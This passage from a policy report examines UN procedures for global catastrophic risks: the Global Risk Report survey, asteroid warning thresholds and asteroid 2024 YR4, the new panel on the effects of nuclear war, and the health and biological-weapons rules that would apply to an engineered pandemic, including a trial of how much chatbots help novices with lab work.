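Summaries of the report differ in how much prominence they give AI. IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* puts it in the headline, whereas Dawn and Voronoi emphasise the environment. Voronoi's top ten risks by importance include climate inaction, pollution, false information, inequality, geopolitical tension, mass movement of people and large-scale war, which leaves at most three places for AI, biological risks and everything else. The summaries may be using different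 measures. A risk of middling importance can still be a serious vulnerability if institutions are badly prepared for it.

This kind of importance score also tends to understate existential risks. Suppose respondents score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and researchers multiply the two. Pollution might score 5 for likelihood and 4 for severity, giving 20. A catastrophe from AI or an engineered pathogen might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, giving 5. Unlike the expected-loss calculations used for floods, the severity scale has a ceiling, so an event that killed ten million people and one that killed everybody would both score 5 for severity.

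The selection of the sample is a bigger problem than its size. A random sample of 1,100 would give percentages accurate to within about three points, but the UN surveyed "stakeholders", people with some connection to the subject. The average of eight respondents per country is also too few to measure opinion in any one country. The responses date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how the same people would rate AI now.

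Such a survey can show what influential people worry about and where they think institutions are weak, but not how likely a catastrophe is or how ready anyone is for it. NUS News' *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern*, from the university that helped to run the survey, blurs this distinction when it reports that institutions are "dangerously unprepared". The researchers measured whether respondents thought so. Respondents who had just lived through COVID-19 had good grounds for that opinion, but fewer will have had any experience of governments handling a failing AI system.

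The report closes with four scenarios, called breakdown, status quo, progress and breakthrough. IISD explains that they are meant to connect people's perceptions with possible actions and outcomes, and are not forecasts. The report also attributes weak joint action to mistrust, gaps in information and a lack of priorities, consensus and accountability. Several of these problems had already appeared in the negotiations over the Emergency Platform.

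The UN secretariat issued the Global Risk Report, and governments did not negotiate or adopt its findings. Guterres attached some commitments to it, including the immediate creation of a task team on false information and related risks. He could do this on his own authority, which he could not do with the Emergency Platform. Repeating the survey with the same questions would make it more useful, because changes in the answers over several years would be easier to interpret than a single ranking.

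## Asteroid impact and nuclear war as earlier global hazards at the UN

The Emergency Platform would have given the UN a procedure for global shocks of every kind. The UN already has such a procedure for asteroid impacts, and astronomers first used it for a real asteroid in January 2025. Nuclear war worries many researchers more than asteroids do, but the UN has no comparable procedure for it. Instead, the General Assembly has twice asked scientists what a nuclear war would do to the world, in the 1980s and in December 2024.

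### The warning network and its triggers

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories and institutes that find asteroids, track them and calculate whether any could hit Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies to work out how a spacecraft could inspect or deflect an asteroid. Both began in 2014, after the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space endorsed an expert team's recommendations and the General Assembly welcomed them. One aim, according to IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017), was to ensure that developing countries with little ability to predict an impact would hear of any threat.

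Neither group is based on a treaty. Members of the warning network sign a statement of intent, and a NASA official coordinates their work. The network had eight signatories in 2017. By February 2025 it had 61, from 28 countries. When the network issues a warning, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes it to every member state.

The two groups agreed on numerical triggers for three kinds of action:

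| Action | Time until impact | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network warns governments | No limit | Above 1% | Above 10 metres |
| Countries begin to prepare on the ground | Within 20 years | Above 10% | Above 20 metres |
| The planning group begins to plan missions | Within 50 years | Above 1% | Above 50 metres |

IAWN and SMPAG describe the 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people too easily and warning them too late. They also wanted a number that ordinary people and governments could understand. The 10-metre limit exists because most larger objects have effects that reach the ground. The 20-metre limit is based on the 2013 event over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, when an object about 18 metres across caused surprising damage. Mission planning starts up to 50 years ahead because a spacecraft may first have to visit the asteroid and measure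 it.

The triggers work poorly for the most extreme cases. They set a minimum size, but above it they require the same 1% probability of impact whether an asteroid is the size of a house or large enough to kill everyone. A 0.5% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 41 million expected deaths, yet it would not require a formal warning to governments. The danger would almost certainly become public anyway, because the centres that calculate orbits routinely publish much smaller probabilities. Lowering the probability threshold as size increases would close the gap in formal warnings with almost no downside.

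### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile, part of the University of Hawaii's ATLAS survey, first recorded the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The orbit centres soon published a possible impact date of 22 December 2032. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, call the asteroid the most significant impact threat in almost two decades.

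| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | The estimate was above the warning threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | The network notified the UN and the planning group |
| 30 January | 1.3% | The UN notified all 193 member states |
| Early February | 1.9% | The planning group met in Vienna |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaked |
| 21 February | Below 1% | The network kept observing to confirm the drop |
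| 24 February | 0.004% | The network gave the all-clear |

This asteroid was large enough to threaten a city but not humanity. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put its size at 40–90 metres and warned that, at the larger end of that range, blast damage could reach up to 50 kilometres from the impact. A circle of that radius covers about 0.0015% of the Earth's surface. The places at risk lay along a corridor across the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia, much of it open water. A hit on a large city could have been among the worst disasters in history, but the death toll would have been far below the threshold of 800 million.

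Astronomers expect an estimate to rise and then fall in this way, though the change puzzled many people. Their early observations left the asteroid's position on the impact date uncertain, so they calculated a long strip of possible positions, and the Earth covered a small part of it. Each new observation shortened the strip, and while the Earth remained inside, it covered a growing share. If every point on the strip is equally likely, the Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide, has a 1.3% chance of being hit when the strip is about 980,000 kilometres long and a 3.1% chance when it is about 410,000. Once the shrinking strip no longer included the Earth, the chance fell almost to zero.

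There is also a limit to how often such an estimate can climb. If astronomers calculate it properly, today's probability equals the average of the values it might take later. A 1.3% chance can therefore reach 3.1% in no more than about 42% of cases (1.3 ÷ 3.1) and 10% in no more than 13%, so the peak in February was fairly ordinary. IAWN had told governments in its first notice that the figure might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below 1%. That was probably the most useful sentence in the notice, since governments that read it had less reason to panic in the following weeks or to feel misled afterwards.

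### What the planning group did

The planning group's trigger was harder to apply than the network's. The asteroid met the group's criteria for date and probability, but the size threshold was 50 metres and the asteroid was estimated at 40 to 90 metres. An asteroid at the top of that range would have about eleven times the mass of one at the bottom. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the estimate to 60 metres, give or take 7, but only on 26 March, a month after the all-clear.

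At its meeting on 5–6 February, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) decided that it was too early for immediate action (SMPAG, *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, 2025). Its chair told a UN subcommittee that recommending particular missions would be "premature" and that the group would look again around the end of April, or sooner if the threat grew (SMPAG statement, 2025). The decision was reasonable because better observations were due within weeks and a mission would have been expensive.

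It would have been much harder to justify in May. The asteroid was about to become too faint to see from Earth and would not return until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. If the estimated chance of impact had been 5% when it faded from view, governments would have had to pay for a spacecraft that would probably prove unnecessary, or wait three years for better information and perhaps lose the chance to act. Asked that October whether 2026 would have been too late to start, the group's chair said it would have been extremely challenging but not necessarily too late, according to notes by IAWN (2025). He said the real case "never got that far", unlike the group's exercises.

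The warning half of the system passed a real test. Three centres calculated the orbit independently, and the network began to coordinate the notice only after they agreed that the chance of impact was above 1%. The UN was still able to tell every government within three days of the 1.2% estimate. In early February IAWN (2025) also gave governments an unusually clear promise to write again if the chance rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid went out of view.

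In late 2004 astronomers estimated an almost 3% chance that the asteroid Apophis, about 375 metres across, would hit the Earth in 2029. The alarm ended within days, when astronomers found older images of the asteroid in an archive. There was no warning network then to inform governments. For 2024 YR4, the network coordinated new observations on some of the world's largest telescopes in the second half of February, so that teams could check one another's work without duplicating it. Micheli and colleagues credit these observations with ruling out an impact with the Earth.

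Participants also found things to improve. The asteroid was discovered during the Christmas holidays, and the alert coincided with wildfires in California and the US presidential inauguration. Some institutions were unsure whether to publish the impact corridor, although much of the data was already public. The European Space Agency reported that the centres settled differences between their figures before posting them. This kept the message consistent but caused a short delay, which matters little when any impact would be almost eight years away.

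The triggers also did not cover impacts on the Moon, which 2024 YR4 still had a chance of hitting after the all-clear. Micheli and colleagues thought such an impact could matter for people on Earth. In February 2026, IAWN (2026) decided that impacts beyond Earth require no formal alert, though it might send one if people there were in danger. The next month, new data from the Webb telescope ruled out a lunar impact.

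Asteroid warning is therefore now a standing procedure, and it worked as planned. But it covers information much more firmly than action, and doesn't oblige any state to launch a mission, pay for one or evacuate a city.

### The 1988 study of nuclear war

The UN first looked at the worldwide effects of nuclear war at the height of the debate over whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter. In December 1985 and December 1986, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to have experts study the subject. The experts met three times, and he delivered their report, *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war*, in May 1988.

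According to the UN's summary, the *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War*, published in 1989, concluded that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide, and that the risk would be greatest if the weapons struck large cities and industrial centres in the northern hemisphere in summer. Cities contain a lot of flammable material, and in summer the loss of sunlight would come while crops were growing.

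In December 1988 the General Assembly commended the study to all member states and invited them to send their views by the following September. A later UN report shows that Egypt, Finland and Poland were among those that did. The UN then produced no comparable study of the subject for more than three decades, during which climate models improved greatly and several more countries acquired nuclear weapons.

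### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

In October 2024, a group of 20 countries led by Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new study of the effects of nuclear war. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), China voted in favour, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. France and the United Kingdom had reportedly lobbied other NATO members, but eight of them supported the proposal, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN.

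The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/238 on 24 December. Its voting record shows 136 in favour, 3 against, 29 abstaining and 25 not voting. The number of countries not voting rose by nine, so the drop of eight votes in favour is probably due to the date, Christmas Eve.

The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) creates an independent panel of 21 scientists to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scale, over days, weeks and decades. Their subjects include the climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. They may review existing studies and commission new ones, including computer models, and they must say where more research is needed. The mandate doesn't cover how likely a nuclear war is or how to prevent one.

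The panel has few resources for such a broad task. Its members are volunteers who must meet online at least once a quarter, and the UN can provide rooms and webcasts for up to ten days of consultations a year in 2025 and 2026. The resolution encourages states to contribute money but doesn't require it. New climate and crop modelling would be expensive, so the panel will probably rely mostly on research that others have already funded.

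Britain objected to the panel, arguing that governments already knew enough. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, David Riley pointed out that states had recognised the devastation such a war would cause in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and had reaffirmed it many times since. The French ambassador, Camille Petit, similarly said that the panel could not add anything new, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*.

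Both ambassadors are right that no government needs a panel to learn that nuclear war would be terrible. But Egypt or Bangladesh can't work out from that how much grain it would lose after a war between other countries, which a food ministry would need to know. The physicist Zia Mian of Princeton University argued that the study would also help people in nuclear-armed states understand the consequences for themselves as well as for their enemies. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, saw "no good rationale" for refusing an independent study, according to the group's *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024).

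Opponents could have made a better argument from the resolution's text. It calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the most effective guarantee against nuclear war, and it acknowledges evidence of large-scale, long-term effects before the panel has reviewed any. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence might reasonably expect its critics to use the report against it. That concern is a reason to watch how the panel works, but a weak reason to forgo the research, because the mandate also requires the panel to identify where scientists agree and disagree.

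On 17 July 2025, the UN Secretary-General named the members of an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The chair is Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist and former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The members listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* include specialists in radiation, animal feed, supply chains and public health. They also include Masao Tomonaga, a Nagasaki doctor who survived the atomic bombing of the city. Two members work at institutions with close ties to nuclear weapons, the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and the China Academy of Engineering Physics. No member is listed with a post in Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, so the panel has less direct access to expertise from five of the nine nuclear-armed states.

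Cetto spoke to the disarmament committee in October 2025, and the resolution calls for another progress briefing during the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. In March 2026, the panel's official page, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, listed seven fields of research but no findings. The final report is due at the Assembly's 2027 session.

### How many people might starve

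The 2023 briefing note on escalating hazards puts the toll of a nuclear-winter famine at up to 5 billion deaths, which is about 60% of humanity. This figure is a ceiling for a very severe war, not a forecast for nuclear war in general.

Any such estimate depends on a chain of assumptions:

1. how many weapons explode over cities, as opposed to missile silos or ships;
2. how much smoke each burning city produces;
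3. how much of that smoke rises high enough to stay in the air for years, instead of washing out in the rain;
4. how far harvests fall for a given loss of sunlight;
5. how people respond, for example by rationing food, eating grain they now feed to animals, or banning exports.

A sceptic can question every step, and small errors compound. If, for illustration, the first four steps multiply and each assumption is twice as high as it should be, the toll would be sixteen times too high, and 5 billion deaths would become about 310 million. That is still several times the deaths in the Second World War, but well below the 10% threshold. Real famine deaths don't rise in proportion to lost harvests, because food reserves might absorb a small loss while a large one could cause trade to collapse. The estimate could also be too low for a smaller war, if cities produced more smoke than modellers assumed.

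The new panel could contribute most to the second, third and fourth steps, which are questions of physics and farming. The first step depends on governments' secret war plans, so scientists have to invent scenarios, and the fifth depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. The panel would therefore do more good by publishing results for several wars of different sizes than a single total.

### Measurable odds and secret plans

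The flood calculation at the start of the report began with the probability of the event. Astronomers could calculate the probability of an impact by 2024 YR4, revise it daily and publish it. Nobody has a credible way to measure the probability of nuclear war, and the panel's mandate covers only the consequences. Without a probability to compare with a threshold, a trigger like the 1% rule is impossible.

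Anyone with a good enough telescope can check where an asteroid is, and the asteroid doesn't react to what people say about it. Publishing a 3% chance of impact left the chance unchanged. If the UN published a 3% chance of nuclear war between two named countries, each might put its forces on higher alert, and the announcement could make the war more likely. The two countries would also hold the best evidence and have strong reasons to hide it. (Outbreaks of disease fall somewhere in between, since a government may want to conceal one but has a duty to report it.)

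Governments also share an interest in avoiding an asteroid impact. American, Chinese and European officials attended the same meeting on 2024 YR4, and none of them gained from the threat. Governments with nuclear weapons, however, believe that their arsenals make their countries safer. France and Britain could therefore support the asteroid groups and vote against a study of nuclear war without contradicting themselves.

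The contrast becomes less clear once someone proposes to deflect an asteroid. A spacecraft that pushes too weakly may only move the point of impact along the corridor of possible impact sites. A failed mission against 2024 YR4 might have shifted it from the Atlantic to a city in Africa or South Asia, and people there could have blamed a human decision. The planning group is reviewing a draft report on failed missions and collecting research on using nuclear devices against asteroids, according to the *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). Its legal working group is studying who should decide on such a mission and who would be liable for the damage. In February 2025 the planning group was still seeking money for the coordinator of that work, whose funding had run out in August 2024.

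## Engineered pandemics between the health rules and the weapons ban

The International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous disease outbreaks, whatever the cause, although governments have no comparable duty to disclose how close they are to nuclear war. If someone spread the disease on purpose, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Security Council also become relevant. No international body has clear authority to establish whether an outbreak began with a laboratory accident. The rules that apply therefore depend partly on the outbreak's origin, which investigators may not learn for years, if at all.

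### An outbreak that nobody can explain

Suppose hospitals in a port city admit 40 people in one week with a severe lung disease that no test can identify. The city has a live-animal market and an institute that studies viruses, and an anonymous group claims online to have caused the outbreak. The table shows which bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO), would act if the outbreak came from the market, the institute or the group.

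| Cause | Who would respond | Main rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural infection | National health authorities and WHO | International Health Regulations | WHO can only recommend measures |
| Laboratory accident | The same bodies and the laboratory's national regulator | The same regulations | No outside body has a right to inspect the laboratory |
| Attack by a group | Health bodies and the police | The regulations and Security Council resolution 1540 | The resolution deals mostly with prevention |
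| Attack by a state | Health bodies, UN investigators and the Security Council | The regulations and the Biological Weapons Convention | The treaty has no inspectors, and a permanent member can veto Council action |

The first weeks of the response are much the same whatever the pandemic's origin. Doctors isolate patients, laboratories look for the pathogen and officials trace contacts. Sundaram and Mani think public health bodies would probably run the response even to a deliberate pandemic, while the weapons treaty and the Council dealt with blame and punishment. This is reassuring because doctors can start saving lives before anyone has settled the origin.

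Not knowing how an outbreak began does harm. If it began with an accident at a research institute, the staff there know the most about the pathogen but also have the most reason to stay quiet. After an attack, other cities would need to watch for a second release. A government that suspects a rival of causing the outbreak may also stop sharing samples with it, which slows the search for a vaccine.

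The UN disarmament office has tried to prepare for some of this with a Bio-Emergency Management Framework, a plan for who would do what after a deliberate release. More than a dozen organisations, including WHO and Interpol, helped develop it. According to Sundaram and Mani, the framework is informal and non-binding, and its detailed scenarios are internal documents. It may help officials who already know one another, but it does not yet qualify as a standing procedure on our levels of adoption.

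The origin of a pandemic can remain uncertain for years. In June 2025, more than five years after the first COVID-19 cases, WHO's advisory group on the origins of pathogens reported that it still could not establish how the pandemic began. It thought most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information the group had requested.

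### The duty to report

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. When a national health authority learns of a possible emergency, it has to answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

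If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. The amended text published by the Council of the EU sets the deadline at 24 hours after the authority has assessed the event. The port city's outbreak is serious and unexpected, so the duty would apply even before any traveller fell ill.

Under the regulations, national authorities should also assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so WHO should hear of the outbreak within about three days. But neither time limit starts until a report reaches the national authority. If cases double every five days and a nervous local official holds the report back for three weeks, the 40 cases will grow to more than 700.

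The regulations require governments to share information about unexpected events "irrespective of origin or source", so a government can't withhold it because the cause is uncertain. This requirement is probably the regulations' most useful feature for an engineered pandemic. But WHO cannot punish a government that withholds information, and outside reviews of a country's preparedness are voluntary. Sundaram and Mani quote research from the COVID-19 period which found that many countries applied the regulations only in part, did not know them well enough or deliberately ignored them.

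WHO's Director-General can respond to a report by declaring a public health emergency of international concern, usually on the advice of an emergency committee. Governments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", on 1 June 2024, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. WHO (2024) sent governments the new text that September, and it took effect for most a year later. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

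A pandemic emergency is an infectious disease that spreads widely in several countries, exceeds what their health systems can handle, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and requires a response from whole governments and societies. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. The Director-General can therefore declare one before most of the damage occurs, whereas the criteria for the abandoned Emergency Platform mostly measured damage already done.

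Neither declaration gives WHO the power to give orders. WHO issues temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore, and encourages donors and health agencies to do more. The Ebola epidemic of 2026 shows the limits of these declarations. By 16 May, officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026). WHO then declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency, and warned that the outbreak might already be larger than reported. Six months later, WHO (2026) reported a total of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces.

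The epidemic might have grown faster without the declaration, so this doesn't prove that the declaration failed. Responders had no approved vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola, and armed violence made the region hard to work in. But WHO raised the alarm while the reported numbers were still in the hundreds, and the epidemic grew enormously anyway, which suggests that an earlier warning is of limited use if nobody can act on it.

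The United States had left WHO earlier that year. HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026) noted that this might reduce American access to information about infectious diseases. WHO could lose too, because it relied on American laboratories and money.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations. It covers prevention, technology transfer, a global supply network and the production of medical goods in more parts of the world. It is meant to become a binding treaty once 60 countries have ratified it. However, governments postponed the hardest question to an annex, and no country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*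 (2026).

The annex would set up a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing, in which countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries have good reason to want this in writing, because they waited longer than rich countries for COVID-19 vaccines.

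The dispute is largely about whether anyone could enforce the exchange. Developed countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. If nobody knows which company downloaded a sequence, it is hard to make that company share the vaccine it produces. Supporters of open access can answer that registration and contracts might slow researchers when days matter.

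Anonymous access to genetic data also matters for security. Data that helps a company design a vaccine might help someone else recreate or alter the pathogen, and a record of users would at least give investigators somewhere to start. Registration would not stop a careful attacker, who could use a false name or get a copy from a colleague. Still, the security benefit is a reason to favour registration that is separate from the dispute over vaccines.

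The agreement should cover engineered pathogens if negotiators keep their draft definition. In September 2026 the definition covered "any pathogen" that could spread continuously between people and cause a pandemic emergency, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a piece for the advocacy group Third World Network. Negotiators were still discussing a non-exhaustive list of pathogens and whether to exclude influenza. A newly made pathogen could not be on any list, so the general wording matters more here.

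The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on both access and benefits, with three more rounds planned for January to March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, a year later than governments first intended. Ratification would take longer. If the port city's outbreak began today, officials could use the health regulations but could not rely on any of the agreement's promises about vaccines.

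### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons, while the Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use. The convention prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, and does not list forbidden organisms. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

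This wording covers pathogens that nobody had imagined in 1972, which is a strength when technology changes quickly. It also makes compliance hard to check, because vaccine factories and weapons factories use much the same equipment, so inspectors would have to judge the quantities, the records and the purpose. The convention provides for no inspectors. Governments began negotiating a legally binding verification protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

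CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that the convention has still played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That seems plausible, since few governments now want to admit to having them. But the Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining, so the absence of known programmes is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks.

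A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia did both in 2022, when it accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the treaty. No state had used Article VI before. According to Sundaram and Mani, the consultations ended without consensus, and the Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence. Any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself, so the United States could have blocked this one even if the evidence had been strong.

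Article VII requires members to help a state that has suffered from a violation of the treaty. In our example, the port city's government might have to wait for a finding that an attack took place before this help arrived. Aid for an ordinary epidemic does not require such a finding, which is another reason to send aid through health bodies.

### The working group's last five days

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics, including scientific developments, verification, national laws and assistance after an attack. The group works by consensus, so one country can block the whole report.

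The ninth session, on 17–21 August 2026, adopted only a short procedural report. By the end of the following week, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This percentage may overstate how close the group is to success. Countries' agreement to each paragraph is conditional on their accepting the entire report later, so a failure at the end would release them from all of it. The chair had also set aside some of the most divisive subjects, including the role of consensus in any new bodies.

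Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. In August the United States also objected, questioning references to legally binding verification and opposing trust fund contributions from donors outside the treaty. Yet in September 2025 President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The two positions might be compatible if he meant a voluntary system, but governments are unlikely to open secret facilities if they can refuse.

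Even a full agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft would create another group to discuss verification. A proposal reported in the UN transcript of the session would have this group consider prohibited activities, agents and toxins in certain quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. These are the right subjects to discuss, and almost all of that wording now has formal agreement.

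The more immediate gains would be two new mechanisms, one to advise members on science and technology and the other to help poorer members use biology for peaceful purposes. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference that created the working group, called them the first step towards a more solid institution. He also warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

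The working group's tenth and last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The next two review conferences are due in 2027, on dates that members have yet to set, and in 2032. The chair therefore wants measures that the 2027 conference can put into effect at once. Some delegates already wonder privately whether a different forum would be better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, because investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice behind them would fall within its remit. But the protocol bans only use, so it is a poor basis for finding a weapon before someone uses it.

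### Terrorists and the Secretary-General's investigators

The convention binds states, not groups like the anonymous one in the port city. The Security Council addressed this gap in 2004 with resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to refrain from helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also pass and enforce laws against such activity and control the relevant materials. Unlike most of the texts in this report, the resolution binds countries without requiring their signature.

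A Council committee monitors how countries carry out the resolution, mainly by examining what they report about their own laws, and does not inspect laboratories. A country could have an excellent law against biological terrorism but nobody trained to enforce it. The resolution would probably do the most good years before an outbreak, for example by leading a government to require better locks and staff checks at its virus institute. Those measures, though designed to prevent theft, would also make some accidents less likely.

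Any UN member that suspected an attack could ask the Secretary-General to investigate. The General Assembly gave him this role in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the next year. This standing procedure has no permanent inspectors, so he can send a team drawn from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance.

The mechanism has investigated chemical weapons several times, most prominently in Syria in 2013, but never biological ones. The Syria team confirmed that sarin had been used on a large scale, but its mandate did not include identifying who used it. A biological case could be much harder. A nerve agent makes people ill within minutes, whereas a disease may spread for weeks before anyone suspects a crime, and by then most patients will have caught it from other people rather than directly from the attack. The team also needs permission to enter the country,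 which would be easy to get from the port city's government if it had requested the investigation, but hard to get from a government that was hiding an accident.

### AI and the barriers to misuse

In his opening remarks at the August session of the working group, the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, pointed to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously found in nature. CBW Events quotes him as saying that the combination of AI and biology was creating "new security challenges" as well as opportunities for medicine. He feared these abilities would advance faster than governments could learn to prevent their misuse. His remarks carry much less weight than a text adopted by states.

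The proposed science mechanism could follow the subject more closely. Under wording agreed in August, its review group would report to members every year, and it could set up temporary groups on particular questions. Annual reports would be much better than a conference every five years, though AI developers often release several generations of a model in that time.

An AI chatbot could explain methods to an attacker with little training, while a specialised AI design tool could help an expert produce something new. Either attacker would still have to obtain materials and do delicate work by hand. A test of written answers can't show how much AI helps with that work, so testing people in a laboratory is more informative.

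*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI chatbots help novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together modelled part of the work involved in producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use chatbots or one that could use only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

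These results are somewhat reassuring about beginners, but very uncertain. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. By our own calculation, numbers that small are compatible with effects ranging from chatbots cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. When the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots of mid-2025 probably gave novices little or no advantage and did not make them competent virologists.

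We also learn little from the trial about trained biologists or the design tools that worried Meyer. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so governments should treat the result as a baseline and repeat the experiment regularly. Citing the result in 2027 as proof that AI does not help would be a mistake.

### Whether the rules fit a global catastrophe

Researchers have a definition of global catastrophic biological risk that would suit the port city well, because it depends on the scale of the disaster regardless of its cause. The definition, as quoted by Sundaram and Mani, covers pathogens that emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or are released deliberately, if they could cause a disaster beyond the combined control of governments and the private sector.

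Sundaram and Mani find that governance usually follows the type of hazard, not the size of its possible effects. The weapons convention covers an attack whether it makes ten people ill or could kill a billion, but it doesn't cover a natural pandemic that could kill as many. Resolution 1540 also has no threshold for scale.

The health regulations come closest to having a scale of severity, but its highest level is a pandemic emergency. COVID-19 would have met that definition, and so would a disease that killed a hundred times as many people. WHO has no higher level to declare and no separate plan for the second case. The scale reflects experience with past pandemics. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic killed at most 5.4% of humanity by the highest estimate that Sundaram and Mani give, about half the usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

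A good reply to this criticism is that the laboratories, trained staff and reporting habits countries build for ordinary outbreaks are the ones they would need in the worst case. A team that traces measles every year will be better at tracing an engineered virus than a special unit that has waited a decade for its first case. A rule that applied only to catastrophes might also come into force too late, because nobody can tell from the first 40 patients how large an outbreak will become.

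The reply is strongest for early detection, as the three-week delay in the port city shows. It is weaker for treatment, because if cases doubled every five days, ten times as many hospital beds would last only about 17 days longer. Planners preparing for ordinary outbreaks also tend to assume that an outbreak starts in one place and that other countries can send help, but an attacker could release a pathogen in many cities at once.

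A very deadly pandemic would also cause problems that health ministries do not normally plan for. If workers at power stations, waterworks and food warehouses stayed at home for fear of infection, people could die from the failure of these services as well as from the disease. Stockpiling protective equipment for those workers would help whether the pathogen came from an animal, an accident or an attack. The health regulations call for countries to maintain surveillance, laboratories and trained staff, but do not require countries to keep essential services such as electricity running.

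## AI before the Security Council

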